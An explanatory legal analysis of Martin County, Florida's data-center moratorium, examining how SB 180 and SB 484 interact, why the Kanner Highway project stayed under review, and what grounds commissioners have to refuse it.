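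Some supporters add that a county that hesitates will lose the investment to its neighbors. Pellegrino, from an advocacy group, made this argument against the pause in Citrus County, where the Deltona Corporation wants to rezone about 800 acres of an industrial park to include data centers, according to The Floridian's *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons*. The argument is weaker when neighboring counties have also paused. Palm Beach County, to the south, had already stopped taking large applications when Martin County voted, so a developer turned away from Kanner Highway could not simply apply there instead.

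The land-use argument depends almost entirely on zoning. County staff found the South Florida Gateway application deficient on traffic, and a data center of the same size would put far fewer trucks on Kanner Highway once construction ended. On industrial land, with air cooling, well-shielded equipment and generators far from the school, the project might bother its neighbors less than another distribution center would. On agricultural land, the developer would first have to persuade the commissioners to allow industry there, and the comparison with warehouses would help little.

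## Does Florida law allow a county to pause data centers?

Florida law probably allows a county to pause the largest data centers, but no Florida court has ruled on the question. A county can normally suspend a type of development for a limited time while it writes rules. SB 180, which the Legislature passed in 2025 after three hurricanes, took away much of that power until October 2027. SB 484, a 2026 law on data centers, may have restored part of it. County Attorney Elysse Elder advised Martin County's commissioners in August that SB 484 did restore some of it.

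### What SB 180 forbids

Section 28 of the act causes most of the difficulty. As printed in Laws of Florida's *Ch. 2025-190* (2025), it prevents the counties and municipalities it covers from proposing or adopting any of the following before October 1, 2027:

- a moratorium on construction, reconstruction or redevelopment of property that the hurricanes damaged
- "more restrictive or burdensome" amendments to a comprehensive plan or land development regulations
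- more restrictive or burdensome procedures for reviewing or approving site plans, development permits or development orders

The section applies retroactively to August 1, 2024, and makes any measure it forbids void from the start. It covers every county in the federal disaster declarations for Hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton. Arza, Gassant and colleagues (2026) write in *Florida 2026 Legislative Session* that this includes virtually every county in the state. They are lawyers at Holland & Knight, a firm that represents developers.

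The moratorium clause in section 28 would by itself have little effect on Martin County's pause, because it protects only hurricane-damaged property. Section 18 of the act is much broader. For one year after a hurricane makes landfall, it bars moratoriums on construction on any property in counties that are within 100 miles of the storm's track and in a federal disaster declaration. The difference helps the counties because legislators evidently knew how to ban every moratorium, and the narrow clause in section 28 would have little purpose if the clauses after it already banned them all.

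But those other clauses also apply to property that no storm damaged. Wade Voss, then Indiantown's village attorney, told the council that any moratorium ordinance is itself a land development regulation. On that view, a pause that blocks applications the county used to accept is a more restrictive regulation, which section 28 forbids.

Judges and state officials have so far read the restriction broadly. Palm Coast Observer's *Judge rules Palm Coast impact fee increases violate state law* (2026) reported that Circuit Judge Sandra Upchurch ruled against the city of Palm Coast over its higher impact fees, which are charges on new construction, and found them to be a more burdensome land development regulation. A moratorium restricts development more directly than a fee does, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the city was considering an appeal. 1000 Friends of Florida's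 *Local Impacts of SB 180* describes a local policy that the state's Department of Commerce found to violate the law, even though the policy applied only to new development and not to rebuilding after a hurricane.

Developers can also benefit from section 28 without going to court. In February 2025, Miami Beach began requiring the city commission's approval for certain hotels. The owners of one project used SB 180 to skip that step and go directly to the design review board, according to *How Florida's 2025 Emergencies Law Sped Up Hotel Approval on Miami Beach* (Madrid, Sellers and colleagues, 2026).

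The Legislature passed no bill to amend or repeal the law's restrictions in its 2026 regular session. One failed bill, the Florida Senate's *SB 218* (2026), would have rewritten section 28 and applied retroactively to August 2024.

Local governments have also had little success in court. About 25 cities and counties sued the state, arguing among other things that legislators had used a hurricane bill to take away local control over planning. WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025) reported in December that a Leon County circuit judge had declined to block the law but let the challenge proceed. By early 2026 the court had dismissed most of the local governments' claims, largely because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring them, but their claim that the law imposes costs without funding survived. Madrid and colleagues wrote that, as of late July, no court had struck the law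 down in a final ruling.

### What SB 484 added

SB 484 passed the House 92-16 and the Senate 31-6 in March 2026, according to the Florida Senate (2026), and the governor signed it in May. Its provisions on local authority, in section 163.326 of the Florida Statutes, took effect immediately.

Section 163.326 begins with a finding that data centers and other very large electricity users may raise unusual problems of planning, infrastructure and compatibility. The Legislature intends that these "shall be addressed through local comprehensive planning and land development regulations" (Florida Legislature, *An act relating to data centers*, 2026). Under the next subsection, local governments "shall maintain the authority" over planning and land development regulation "granted by law with respect to large load customers", which are customers that meet the 50-megawatt threshold. The section also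 prevents these customers from counting as electric substations, which state law makes harder for local governments to restrict.

The rest of SB 484 covers matters that local zoning handles poorly. Each large load customer must pay the full cost of serving it, including new power lines and generation. Regulators may approve minimum charges, financial guarantees and early termination fees to protect other customers. Utilities had to file compliant rates by October 1, 2026.

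Under the law, a water management district, the regional agency that permits large withdrawals, must refuse a large-scale data center's request for water if the use would harm the area's water resources or if local zoning and the comprehensive plan prohibit it. The district must hold a hearing before approving any such request. An applicant seeking an average of at least 100,000 gallons a day must list its sources, uses and losses of water. A 50-megawatt center cooled by evaporation would need several times that amount, but an air-cooled one would probably need less. The district must also require the center to use treated wastewater instead of fresh water if a suitable supply reaches the property and using it is feasible.

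The confidentiality provision makes only a modest change. A company considering a Florida site can ask an economic development agency to keep its plans secret for 12 months. Other businesses can get up to 12 months more, but data centers no longer can. An early version of the bill, summarized in the Florida Senate's *Committee Meeting Expanded Agenda* (2026), would have restricted agencies' nondisclosure agreements, but the Legislature left that out of the final law. Residents may therefore still learn of a project late.

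Legislators also ordered an independent study of large-scale data centers, with recommendations on where to put them and how to reduce their effects. It is due by July 1, 2027, almost four months before Martin County's pause is scheduled to end, so county staff could use it when drafting permanent rules.

### Elder's argument

In remarks quoted by WQCS, Elder gave the commissioners an argument for proceeding. Elder said that SB 180 does restrict counties, but that the Legislature later enacted SB 484, which states an intent for local planning and regulations to address data centers. Elder reads SB 484 as encouraging local governments to pass ordinances about them, and said that when the two laws are read together, the later one "usually would kind of provide an avenue" for a moratorium.

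The order of the laws is undisputed. Section 163.326 does not use Elder's word "encourages," but its phrase "shall be addressed" is at least as strong. It is harder to say whether a law that preserves local power over data centers also lifts an existing limit on that power.

A developer could reply that the power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to suspend review of applications. Regulations limit what an applicant can build and where, while a moratorium prevents the county from considering the application at all. SB 484 mentions planning and land development regulation but not moratoriums.

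One weakness of this reply is that Florida courts have generally treated a temporary moratorium as part of the zoning power, provided the government follows the procedure for a zoning ordinance. The reply also creates a problem for the developer. If a moratorium is not a land development regulation, SB 484 does not protect it, but SB 180's ban on burdensome regulations does not apply to it either. The developer would then have to rely on the ban on burdensome procedures and argue that refusing to review an application is a procedure for reviewing it.

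The better reply is that SB 484 lets counties "maintain" authority "granted by law", and to maintain authority is to keep what one already has. SB 180 had already limited that authority when SB 484 took effect, so a judge could conclude that counties kept their reduced power and gained nothing. Courts also avoid finding that one law has silently repealed another, and SB 484 does not mention SB 180. A short exception to section 28 would have settled the matter. The same Legislature considered bills to loosen SB 180 that spring and passed none, which makes it harder to argue that it loosened the law by implication.

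Elder, however, needs only an exception to SB 180 for one kind of land use, not a full repeal. Courts commonly let a later, more specific law prevail over an earlier general one when they cannot give full effect to both. The developer's reading would also give section 163.326 little effect at first. Legislators would have called for local regulations on data centers while leaving counties unable to adopt stricter ones for another 17 months. The provision on water permits also supports the county, since it assumes that local rules may prohibit a data center's planned activities.

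Neither side has a decisive argument. The county's reading better explains why legislators passed section 163.326, while the developer's is closer to the meaning of the word "maintain." The county also has a separate argument, based on the narrow moratorium clause in SB 180, that doesn't depend on Elder's view of SB 484. With both arguments, the pause is somewhat more likely than not to withstand a challenge.

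That estimate holds only for data centers of at least 50 megawatts. SB 484's sentence on local authority covers only large load customers, so it offers little protection to a pause that also stops smaller facilities, as several other counties' pauses do. If Martin County's ordinance covers data centers below 50 megawatts, that part is the easiest to challenge.

### How other counties read the two laws

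Palm Beach County's staff made a written argument nearly identical to Elder's. They reasoned that SB 484 came after SB 180 and does not limit the county's authority over large load customers, so neither the moratorium nor the rules that followed it would conflict with SB 180. They quoted the sentence containing "maintain" and "granted by law" but did not discuss either phrase. Their ordinance was more carefully drafted: it uses the state's 50-megawatt threshold, and it avoids conflict with SB 180's moratorium clause by exempting property damaged by the three hurricanes.

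Before SB 484 became law, Peters, a Pinellas County commissioner, wanted to ban data centers countywide but believed SB 180 made that impossible, WUSF (2026) reported on May 5. Even with SB 484 in place, Daytona Chamber's *County Council Update* (2026) called the legality of such bans unclear, after Volusia County's council asked staff for a complete ban instead of the six-month pause it was considering. Walton County cites SB 484 as authority for its draft ban, but County Attorney Clay Atkinson warned that SB 180 might already constrain the county, according to Mid Bay News.

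A permanent ban is harder to defend than a pause. Jon Jouben, Hernando County's attorney, advised that prohibiting data centers would be a "taking", which would require the government to compensate landowners. *Hernando commission approves 365 day data center moratorium* (Safuto, 2026) reports that the commissioners there adopted a one-year moratorium 4-0 on June 23. Jouben's advice is cautious, since land that cannot hold a data center usually has other valuable uses. The risk is lower still for a temporary halt. In 2002, the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building pause around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

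The one-year length also helps the county under Florida's Bert Harris Act of 1995, which lets property owners seek compensation for some government actions that fall short of a taking. The act generally excludes temporary restrictions, but one that lasts longer than a year may qualify. A longer pause, which Commissioner Eileen Vargas suggested Martin County might need, would therefore add a legal risk that the original pause does not have.

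### Hetherington's caution

Commissioner Stacey Hetherington cast the only vote against the August motion because she doubted the county's legal position. The text of SB 180 supports her doubts more than that lone vote suggests. Section 28 forbids a covered county to "propose" a burdensome regulation as well as to adopt one. A motion telling staff to return with a moratorium is arguably the start of a proposal, so the county had a reason to settle the legal question before voting.

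Any resident or business owner in the county may sue under section 28. A plaintiff whose complaint shows a violation is entitled to a preliminary injunction, which would stop the county from enforcing the pause during the case. If the plaintiff wins, the county must pay the plaintiff's reasonable attorney fees and costs, but the section does not entitle the county to recover its own if it wins.

If a resident or business owner sends written notice of a violation, the county can avoid paying fees by giving notice within 14 days that it intends to repeal the ordinance, then repealing it within another 14 days. The second deadline leaves time for an ordinary repeal at one meeting, but it could be tight if the repeal required two zoning hearings, which take at least 17 days. Section 28 does not clearly require a plaintiff to send written notice of the violation before suing, although section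 18 does.

Ciampi's case for moving quickly also had merit, because developers could keep filing applications while the commissioners studied the law, and each complete application made the eventual pause less useful. But holding the presentation Hetherington wanted at the next meeting would have delayed the county only slightly, and it could have covered the points Elder's short answer left out, especially the word "maintain" and the 50-megawatt limit.

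### The dispute in Indiantown

The same uncertainty held up a pause in Indiantown for months. *Indiantown weighs next steps as data center proposals loom* (Breckenridge, 2026) reported in July that an earlier proposal to suspend applications had stalled over fears that the village would lose state funding. When the newly elected council returned to the idea in late August, Councilmember Janet Hernandez said a pause was "not intended to create unnecessary burdensome regulations", wording close to SB 180's. The council's good intentions would not help much in court, because the test in section 28 is whether a measure is more burdensome.

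Bob Raynes, the attorney for Silver Fox 606, told the council that SB 180 would prohibit either a moratorium or a zoning-in-progress measure, which would hold back applications while the village wrote new rules. He also argued that the company had property rights and expectations. That separate claim could survive even if SB 484 allowed the village to pause later applicants. Voss, the village's lawyer, had his own concerns about SB 180, so both lawyers were urging caution.

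The company made its threat to sue at the September 1 meeting, where the council put off a pause to get a new legal opinion. *Indiantown council delays data center moratorium, fires village manager* (Breckenridge, 2026) reports that James Fishback, who had addressed the county commission a week earlier, disputed that SB 180 barred a pause. One council member told WPTV that the village needed to understand what the law prevented and "what authority remains available".

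The threat delayed the moratorium but did not end it. Breckenridge (2026) reported in *Indiantown moves forward moratorium, new committee for data centers* on November 10 that the council had advanced a pause and a new data center committee, with votes on both due on November 19. The delay helped Silver Fox 606, which brought back its revised project in September, while the village was accepting applications.

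### Challenges in court

Nobody appears to have sued over a data center moratorium in Florida by early December 2026, though at least ten counties had adopted one. The closest Florida case concerned housing. On June 30, 2025, four days after SB 180 became law, the city of Deltona approved a nine-month pause on residential development to study flooding and rapid growth. Developers then gave notice that they intended to sue, according to 1000 Friends of Florida. Deltona could not rely on SB 484, which did not yet exist and does not cover housing.

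The absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that the pauses are legal. Several counties exempted projects already under way, whose developers had the most money at stake and the best reason to sue. A company that has not yet chosen a site can look elsewhere or wait a year, and may not want to sue the commissioners whose approval it will need.

Developers in other states have sued over data center moratoriums. In North Carolina, ECO TIP West LLC is challenging Chatham County's 12-month moratorium, which it alleges unlawfully blocks a 750-megawatt project on land zoned for heavy industry. North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the complaint cites an $11 million investment and vested rights, a landowner's protected claim to have a project judged under earlier rules. In Texas, Hill County commissioners repealed their moratorium two weeks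 after adopting it, when a developer sued for $100 million, and replaced it with a checklist for developers, according to The Texas Tribune. Texas counties have far less power over land use than Florida counties, so Hill County's repeal is a poor guide to Martin County's chances.

Martin County's permanent rules will face the same legal question as its pause, even if nobody sues over the pause. If SB 484 does not override SB 180, the county cannot propose stricter rules until October 1, 2027. Holding two hearings after that date would leave little more than a week before the pause expired. A hurricane in 2027 could delay the rules further by triggering section 18's one-year ban. Hillsborough County avoided some of this risk by planning a moratorium that would start only after SB 180's October deadline, but it has no pause until then.

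## Why did the pause not cover the Kanner Highway project?

The developer filed its application before the county's cutoff, and the application met the county's requirements. The pause blocks new applications, so this one stayed under review.

Florida law probably did not force the commissioners to exempt the Kanner Highway project. Filing an application gives a Florida developer only limited protection, and a county can sometimes hold applications back while it is writing an ordinance. Martin County does not seem to have done so in time to stop this application.

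### The cutoff

News reports give different filing cutoffs for the pause. WJNO used "an earlier initial vote", and Breckenridge used the second reading on October 27. The Kanner Highway developer filed before both votes, so the pause does not cover the project under either cutoff. The difference would matter to a company that filed between the two votes.

WJNO did not date the initial vote. It was most likely the first reading, probably on October 13, but it could have been the August 25 vote that told staff to prepare a proposal. Breckenridge wrote in December that the developer submitted the project "just before" the moratorium took effect, which would be an odd way to describe a filing more than nine weeks earlier. So the developer probably filed in September or the first days of October.

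The requirements the project met were probably those of the completeness review. Staff have seven working days for that check, while a full review of a project this large usually takes months and several rounds of revisions. A developer who filed by October 15 would have had an answer by October 26, the day before the county adopted the ordinance. If the ordinance required applications to be complete by the first reading, the developer would have had to file by about October 1 to be sure of an answer in time.

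Whether a pause covers a project can depend on the cutoff. The table applies three possible cutoff rules to the Kanner Highway project, assuming the first reading was on October 13 and the developer filed shortly before it.

| Projects the pause exempts | Deadline | Kanner Highway project |
|---|---|---|
| Those filed before the first reading | October 13 | Stays under review |
| Those filed before the second reading | October 27 | Stays under review |
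| Those with final site plan approval before adoption | October 27 | Stops until the pause ends |

A pause can also cover pending applications, which is the strictest rule. Another Florida county's draft ordinance from July 2026 would halt work on them and put property owners on notice that new regulations are coming. Under a clause like that, Martin County's staff would have stopped reviewing the Kanner Highway plans in late October.

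The exemption may also cover less than the whole project. Martin County's code defines a development application as a request for development approval submitted to the Growth Management Director, and it counts a request to change the zoning map as one. A rezoning, a master site plan and a final site plan can therefore be separate applications. If the developer had filed only a rezoning request or a master plan by October, it would still need to file a final site plan, possibly during the pause. The county could accept that plan if the ordinance exempts the whole project, but not if it exempts only the applications already filed.

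### When a developer gains protected rights

A vested right is a protected claim to be governed by the earlier rules. Florida courts usually decide who has one by applying equitable estoppel, a fairness rule that stops a government from going back on its own act after someone has reasonably relied on it.

The leading case is *City of Hollywood v. Hollywood Beach Hotel Co.* (1976). Under the test the Florida Supreme Court applied there, a landowner must have relied in good faith on a government act or omission, and must have changed position so much, or taken on such large expenses, that taking the right away would be highly unfair.

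Filing an application does not meet this test, because the government has not yet acted. If a developer spends $1 million on engineering and then files its plans, a court would be unlikely to find estoppel, because the developer had no approval to rely on when it spent the money.

Two other cases show what can be enough. In *Town of Largo v. Imperial Homes Corp.* (1975), a developer bought land after the town had zoned it for multifamily housing, and the town then changed the zoning after neighbors objected. An appeals court held the town to the multifamily zoning. In *Sakolsky v. City of Coral Gables* (1963), an owner had a permit for an apartment building and spent money on the project, even though voters might elect a city commission that opposed it. The new commission revoked the permit. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the owner, finding that an owner could know about political opposition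 and still act in good faith.

*Sakolsky* would help the Kanner Highway developer against an argument that residents' protests had warned it not to rely on the county. But the owner in that case had a permit, and the Kanner Highway developer apparently had only an application that met filing requirements. Finding an application complete commits the county only to reviewing it. The developer would have a better claim if it had bought the land after the county rezoned it for this project. Its claim would be strongest once it had final approval and had begun to build.

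A developer without a vested right can still benefit from the earlier rules. Florida courts generally hold that an owner is entitled to a building permit if the application satisfies the existing rules, unless a change in those rules was already pending. The outcome can therefore depend on when a change becomes "pending."

### Zoning in progress

Without the doctrine of zoning in progress, owners could use the weeks of notice and hearings before a vote to get permits for what the new rule would forbid.

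In *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980), a Florida appeals court asked whether the responsible officials had made "active and documented efforts" that would normally lead to the zoning change. Under that test, a change can be pending before elected officials hold their first hearing on it, but a commissioner's passing remark that data centers need more study would not make a change pending.

Martin County had a plausible case for applying the doctrine starting on August 25 because, according to WQCS, a recorded vote that day directed staff to work on the pause that the commission adopted nine weeks later.

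A developer would have had several answers. The August vote was not on the agenda, as WJNO noted, so property owners had no notice of it. WPTV reported that the commissioners agreed only to discuss a pause, which sounds much less like a pending change. The developer could also have argued that officials drafting a pause had not yet begun to draft a zoning rule. This argument is fairly weak, since the pause is meant to give staff time to write the rules, but the county would have been safer telling staff to start on both.

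An August freeze would also have been as open to challenge under SB 180 as the moratorium, and the county would have faced that challenge weeks sooner.

The county probably did not impose a freeze in August. If it had, an application filed in September or early October would have had to wait. The commission decided on the Hobe Sound rezoning in mid-September, as Breckenridge reported. That is only weak evidence against a freeze, because a freeze on data centers might not have stopped an ordinary industrial rezoning.

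The county may have used the doctrine, or something like it, from the first reading. WJNO's explanation implies that the county would not have considered a request filed after the initial vote, even though the ordinance was not yet law. The county could have announced that it would hold such requests, or the ordinance, once adopted, could have applied to them retroactively. Either method would have covered requests filed in the two weeks between the readings, but not those filed in the seven weeks before the first reading.

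An earlier freeze might not have covered the project. A freeze on new applications would have been enough if the developer filed in September, but the county would have needed a clause covering pending applications if the developer filed before August 25.

### Palm Beach County's freeze and moratorium

Commercial Observer's *Palm Beach County Pauses Data Center Applications* reported that Palm Beach County commissioners voted 5-2 in July to stop new data center applications in the unincorporated area under zoning in progress. In a separate vote, they told staff to draft a moratorium, which they adopted about 11 weeks later.

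A developer who heard about the planned moratorium in July therefore could not file a new application before it. In Martin County, a developer had seven weeks to file between the August motion and the probable date of the first reading.

Residents' growing concerns about Project Tango prompted the freeze, but the freeze did not stop the project. The county continued its review because the developers had already filed, and the project was due before the commission the following week. An August freeze in Martin County would likewise have let review of the Kanner Highway project continue if the developer had already filed.

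Palm Beach County's staff proposed a moratorium that would cover every application submitted on or after the ordinance's effective date, along with any earlier one that staff had not yet found "sufficient", the county's term for complete. A complete application could continue under the rules in force when staff found it sufficient, but the county could still attach conditions to reduce a substantial risk to public health, safety or welfare.

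This rule makes it harder to qualify for the old rules by hurriedly filing a few forms. It also gives staff some power over which applicants qualify, because a slow or strict completeness review could make an applicant miss the deadline. Martin County's limit of seven working days reduces that risk. If staff had found the Kanner Highway application complete before the moratorium took effect, Palm Beach County's rule would also have exempted the project.

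The exemption appeared in the staff's analysis but not in the draft ordinance printed with it. The draft barred the county from accepting, processing or approving any application for zoning approval of a large-scale data center, and its only exception was for property damaged by three hurricanes. Read literally, it would have stopped complete applications as well. Judges can consult a staff report when an ordinance is unclear, but they usually follow clear wording, so an exemption protects a developer more reliably if it is in the ordinance itself.

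Older approvals can also leave room for growth during a pause. *Project Tango grows* (Engelhardt, 2026) reports that on October 7, Palm Beach County staff administratively approved PBA Holdings' request to expand its planned data center space from 200,000 to nearly 700,000 square feet. That was 13 days after the commissioners adopted the moratorium. The expansion may have fallen below the 50-megawatt threshold, or the request may have been complete before the deadline. Either way, a county that wants to hold data centers at their present size needs a pause that covers changes to approved plans as well as new applications.

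### DeSoto County's exemption

DeSoto County's commissioners considered stopping a pending project but decided against it. In June, when they first told their attorney to draft a moratorium, the attorney said it would not apply to pending projects, according to WGCU. These included DCIP Group's request to rezone more than 800 acres for a gas-powered complex.

The county's Planning Commission disagreed and recommended on July 7 that the moratorium include those rezoning applications and last two years instead of one. Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026) reported that the county commissioners instead followed their attorney's advice on both points.

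The attorney's advice was cautious. In March the county had rezoned 34 acres at a decommissioned power plant, where DCIP Group said it would build its first data center. If the company then spent heavily on that site, it could argue estoppel based on the county's decision. It had only requested a decision on the 800 acres. A rezoning applicant is also asking the county to change the rules, so it has a weak argument that the existing rules protect it.

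DeSoto County therefore had little reason to exempt the larger site on estoppel grounds. Avoiding a lawsuit was a better reason, especially with SB 180 in force and no ruling on how SB 484 affects that law. The exemption was also a smaller concession than many residents feared, because commissioners must still vote on a rezoning and so have kept most of their control over the project.

If the Kanner Highway site needs rezoning, the exemption gives the developer a hearing on a request that the commissioners have wide discretion to refuse. If the existing zoning already allows a data center, the exemption helps the developer much more. Ethan Loeb, another attorney for Silver Fox 606, made that kind of claim about the company's land in Indiantown, telling the council that village regulations already allow a data center there as a permitted use, Breckenridge reported.

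### Fairness to applicants and the rush to file

The main argument for protecting filed applications is predictability. Developers choose land, hire engineers and pay review fees under the county's published rules. If commissioners can halt any application once it becomes unpopular, careful applicants face the same risk as careless ones, and builders of housing or shops may also begin to doubt the county's rules. Extending a pause to cover one known project that has already been filed also looks like a decision about that project, made without the evidence and hearing that an individual application would normally receive.

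Neighbors can reasonably reply that a data center may operate for decades, while an applicant at this stage has lost only some time and the cost of its plans. If the county needs new rules because the old ones do not deal properly with noise or power demand, the old rules are as inadequate for a project filed in September as for one filed in November.

An exemption for filed applications also rewards developers who rush to file, and they can learn how long they have from the advertisement for the zoning ordinance. This objection is strongest where an incomplete application qualifies. A company starting from nothing would struggle to produce site plans and technical studies for a million-square-foot project in seven weeks, but one with nearly finished plans could easily file sooner.

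A completeness requirement discourages token filings, and zoning in progress gives developers less time to rush in applications. A county that used both could protect developers who had done serious work before a pause was discussed, while holding back those who applied because of it. Its commissioners would have to order the zoning-in-progress freeze when they first asked for the moratorium, as Palm Beach County's did.

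It is unclear whether the Kanner Highway developer rushed to file before the moratorium. The application came just before the cutoff, but a project that had been in preparation for a year could also have been filed then. The developer's early contacts with the county would be better evidence than the filing date. If the company discussed detailed plans with staff before August 25, it was probably following its own schedule. Residents' suspicion that it rushed would be much more reasonable if it first approached staff in September.

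## Can the commission still refuse the Kanner Highway project?

The commission can still refuse the project, because the exemption from the pause only keeps the application under review. The developer still needs the commissioners' approval before it can build. They can refuse if evidence at the hearing shows that the project fails to meet the rules that apply to it. They have much more freedom to refuse if the site needs rezoning than if its zoning already allows a data center.

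### Approvals, hearings and deadlines

County staff check the plans and recommend a result, but the commissioners make every major decision on a project this large.

| Approval | When the project needs it | Who decides | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive plan amendment | If the plan rules out a data center on the site | Commissioners | Very wide |
| Rezoning | If the zoning district does not permit one | Commissioners | Wide |
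| Master site plan | If the developer builds in phases | Commissioners | Narrow |
| Final site plan | Always | Commissioners | Narrow |
| Building permits | After the final site plan | Staff | Very little |

Hussey reported that residents questioned in November whether they would have a say. They can speak, submit documents and bring expert witnesses at the public hearings before the commissioners vote. A rezoning would give them two hearings, first before the Local Planning Agency and then before the commission. They cannot veto the project, and they get no hearing on building permits.

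Private emails and conversations with commissioners are less useful than testimony, because the developer is entitled to answer anything that might influence the vote. Florida law lets counties address this by having commissioners disclose such contacts at or before the hearing.

State law also gives a county 180 days from the date an application is complete to approve it, approve it with conditions or deny it, if the decision needs a public hearing (section 125.022, Florida Statutes). If staff found the Kanner Highway application complete in October, the period ends in April 2027. The developer and the county can agree to extend it, which is common for large projects. A county that misses the deadline may have to refund application fees, but the applicant does not automatically win approval.

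Without a long extension, the commissioners will therefore vote well before the pause ends in October 2027. They will probably have to judge the project under the current code, because SB 180 may prevent them from even proposing stricter rules until then.

### The search for a way to stop it

Breckenridge reported on December 2 that the commissioners were exploring options to stop the project. Florida law allows only a few, and the safest is to hold the hearing and refuse the project there.

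Staff could instead decide that the existing code does not allow a data center on the site. A Charlotte County planning official read that county's policies this way in June, but the official and the county attorney warned that a developer could appeal, first to the Board of Zoning Appeals and then in court. Commissioners there worried that an appeal would take the decision away from them. Martin County would face a similar risk, especially if its code permits a use that closely resembles a data center.

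Extending the pause to cover this application would stop it for most of a year, but would also give the developer a reason to challenge the whole moratorium under SB 180. The county could offer to buy the land, but the owner would have to agree to sell, and the price would probably be higher because of the possibility of a data center there.

Searching for a way to refuse the project carries a legal risk. Commissioners who will judge an application must give the applicant a fair hearing, and if one promises beforehand to stop the project, the developer can argue that the hearing was biased. Asking the county attorney what the law allows is much safer than announcing a verdict. Florida law lets a commissioner abstain from a quasi-judicial vote to avoid possible bias, but opponents could then lose a vote they need. The commission also doesn't always agree on land use, and it split 3-2 on the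 Hobe Sound rezoning.

### What *Snyder* requires

In a quasi-judicial hearing, commissioners act like judges, applying existing rules to a particular property. The leading Florida case is *Board of County Commissioners of Brevard County v. Snyder* (1993). The Snyders owned half an acre zoned for single-family homes and asked to rezone it for apartments. The county's planning board recommended approval. Neighbors objected, mainly about traffic, and the commissioners refused without giving a reason.

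The Florida Supreme Court held that a rezoning with a limited effect on the public is quasi-judicial, while one that sets policy for a large area is legislative. In a quasi-judicial case, the landowner must first show that the request fits the comprehensive plan and meets the procedural requirements of the zoning ordinance. The county must then show that keeping the existing zoning serves a legitimate public purpose.

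*Snyder* also protects counties' discretion, though it is often cited against counties that give in to angry crowds. The court rejected the idea that landowners are presumptively entitled to the most intensive use the plan allows. If the Kanner Highway site is zoned for farming, and farming also fits the plan, the commissioners could keep that zoning to protect farmland or to keep heavy development away from a school. They would still need evidence that the zoning serves that purpose.

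The county's position is even stronger if the developer needs to change the comprehensive plan. In *Martin County v. Yusem* (1997), which arose after this commission refused a landowner's request, the Florida Supreme Court held that plan amendments are legislative decisions. Courts uphold such decisions if they are "fairly debatable", meaning reasonable people could disagree about them.

The commissioners would have the least power to refuse a site plan on land where the zoning already permits data centers. Even if they thought a data center was a bad use of the land, they would have to approve the plan unless they could identify a standard in the code that it failed, such as one for drainage, height, buffers or compatibility with neighboring land.

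### Which testimony counts

Any refusal in a quasi-judicial hearing needs competent, substantial evidence, which means facts relevant and solid enough that a reasonable person would accept them as support for the conclusion. A judge reviewing the decision does not reweigh the evidence. If the developer's acoustic engineer predicts 40 decibels at the nearest home and a qualified engineer for the neighbors predicts 55, the commissioners may believe either one. The evidence must also relate to a rule, so the higher figure would best support a refusal if the county's limit were between the two.

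Florida courts accept testimony from residents who are not experts when it consists of facts they know. If traffic safety is one of the review standards, a parent could show dated photographs of trucks backed up across the school entrance. A neighbor with a private well could bring ten years of water-level readings, but would probably need a hydrologist to link the project to a future drop in the water level.

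Fear and general opposition carry little legal weight. In *Pollard v. Palm Beach County* (1990), the appeals court whose district includes Martin County held that neighbors' opinions about traffic, noise and light were not enough to justify a refusal. Repeating the opinion that a data center will be too loud adds no evidence, however many people do it. Predictions that home values will fall are also weak evidence unless someone, such as an appraiser, supports them with sales near comparable sites.

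Some objections are reasonable public concerns but poor grounds for refusal. During Palm Beach County's debate on its moratorium, Commissioner Sachs complained that the county did not know who owned Project Tango, WLRN reported. Zoning rules generally control how land is used, not who owns it. Opposition to AI itself would be equally weak grounds.

Evidence about this project therefore matters more than evidence about data centers in general. Residents who want a refusal need the developer's figures for generators, cooling and electricity early enough for someone qualified to check them. The staff report will matter at least as much. If staff find that the project complies, the commissioners can disagree, but they will need other evidence from the hearing.

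### What a refused developer can do

A developer normally has 30 days to ask a circuit court to review a quasi-judicial refusal. The judge checks whether the county gave the developer a fair hearing, applied the correct law and had competent, substantial evidence. If the developer wins, the application usually goes back to the commissioners for another vote. The court does not award damages or grant a permit. Within the same 30 days, the owner can request mediation before a special magistrate under a separate state law.

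Under the Bert Harris Act, an owner can claim compensation if government action "inordinately burdened" an existing use of the property or a vested right to a specific use. An "existing use" can also be a future use that is reasonably foreseeable and not speculative, provided that it suits the land, is compatible with neighboring land uses and has already raised the property's market value.

Suppose a farm is worth $10 million as farmland and would be worth $60 million with approval for a data center. The owner cannot claim the $50 million difference merely because the commissioners refused to rezone. A buyer who paid a farmland price and hoped for a rezoning would have a weak claim, because it would still have the rights it bought. An owner of industrial land whose zoning already listed data centers as a permitted use would have a much stronger claim.

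Before suing, the owner must send the county a claim with an appraisal and wait at least 90 days. The county must make a written settlement offer during that time. It can offer money, a land swap, a change to the project, or no change. If the case continues, a judge decides whether the burden was inordinate and a jury sets the compensation, based on the loss in market value.

These claims give developers leverage long before a court rules on them. A county with a strong case may still have to pay for years of litigation, and commissioners cannot know what a jury would award. But a threat to sue is evidence only that the developer is willing to fight, and the amount it mentions does not indicate whether it would win.

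### Palm Beach County's refusal of Project Tango

Palm Beach County's commissioners refused Project Tango on July 15, 2026, but the vote did not rule out data centers on the site. The county had already approved, most recently in January 2025, a master plan allowing 2.02 million square feet of buildings on the 203 acres. In October 2025 PBA Holdings, one of the landowners, asked to add about 1.67 million more, according to Palm Beach County's *Project Tango*. After revisions in April, the proposed total was 3.59 million. The commissioners were therefore voting on whether to enlarge the approved plan. WLRN's *'Not compatible': Palm Beach County rejects controversial Project Tango AI data center* (2026) reported that the project was expected to draw 600 megawatts.

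Palm Beach County staff found that the request met the code's standards, subject to conditions. The county's Zoning Commission, which advises the county commissioners, disagreed. *Zoning Board denies Project Tango AI data center* (Stet News, 2026) credits Susan Kennedy, a retired attorney on the Zoning Commission, with establishing the basis for its vote, which was that members had heard enough competent, substantial evidence that the project would not comply with the zoning. The county's web page says the Zoning Commission recommended approval, but Stet News and WLRN both reported a vote for denial, so the web page is probably wrong.

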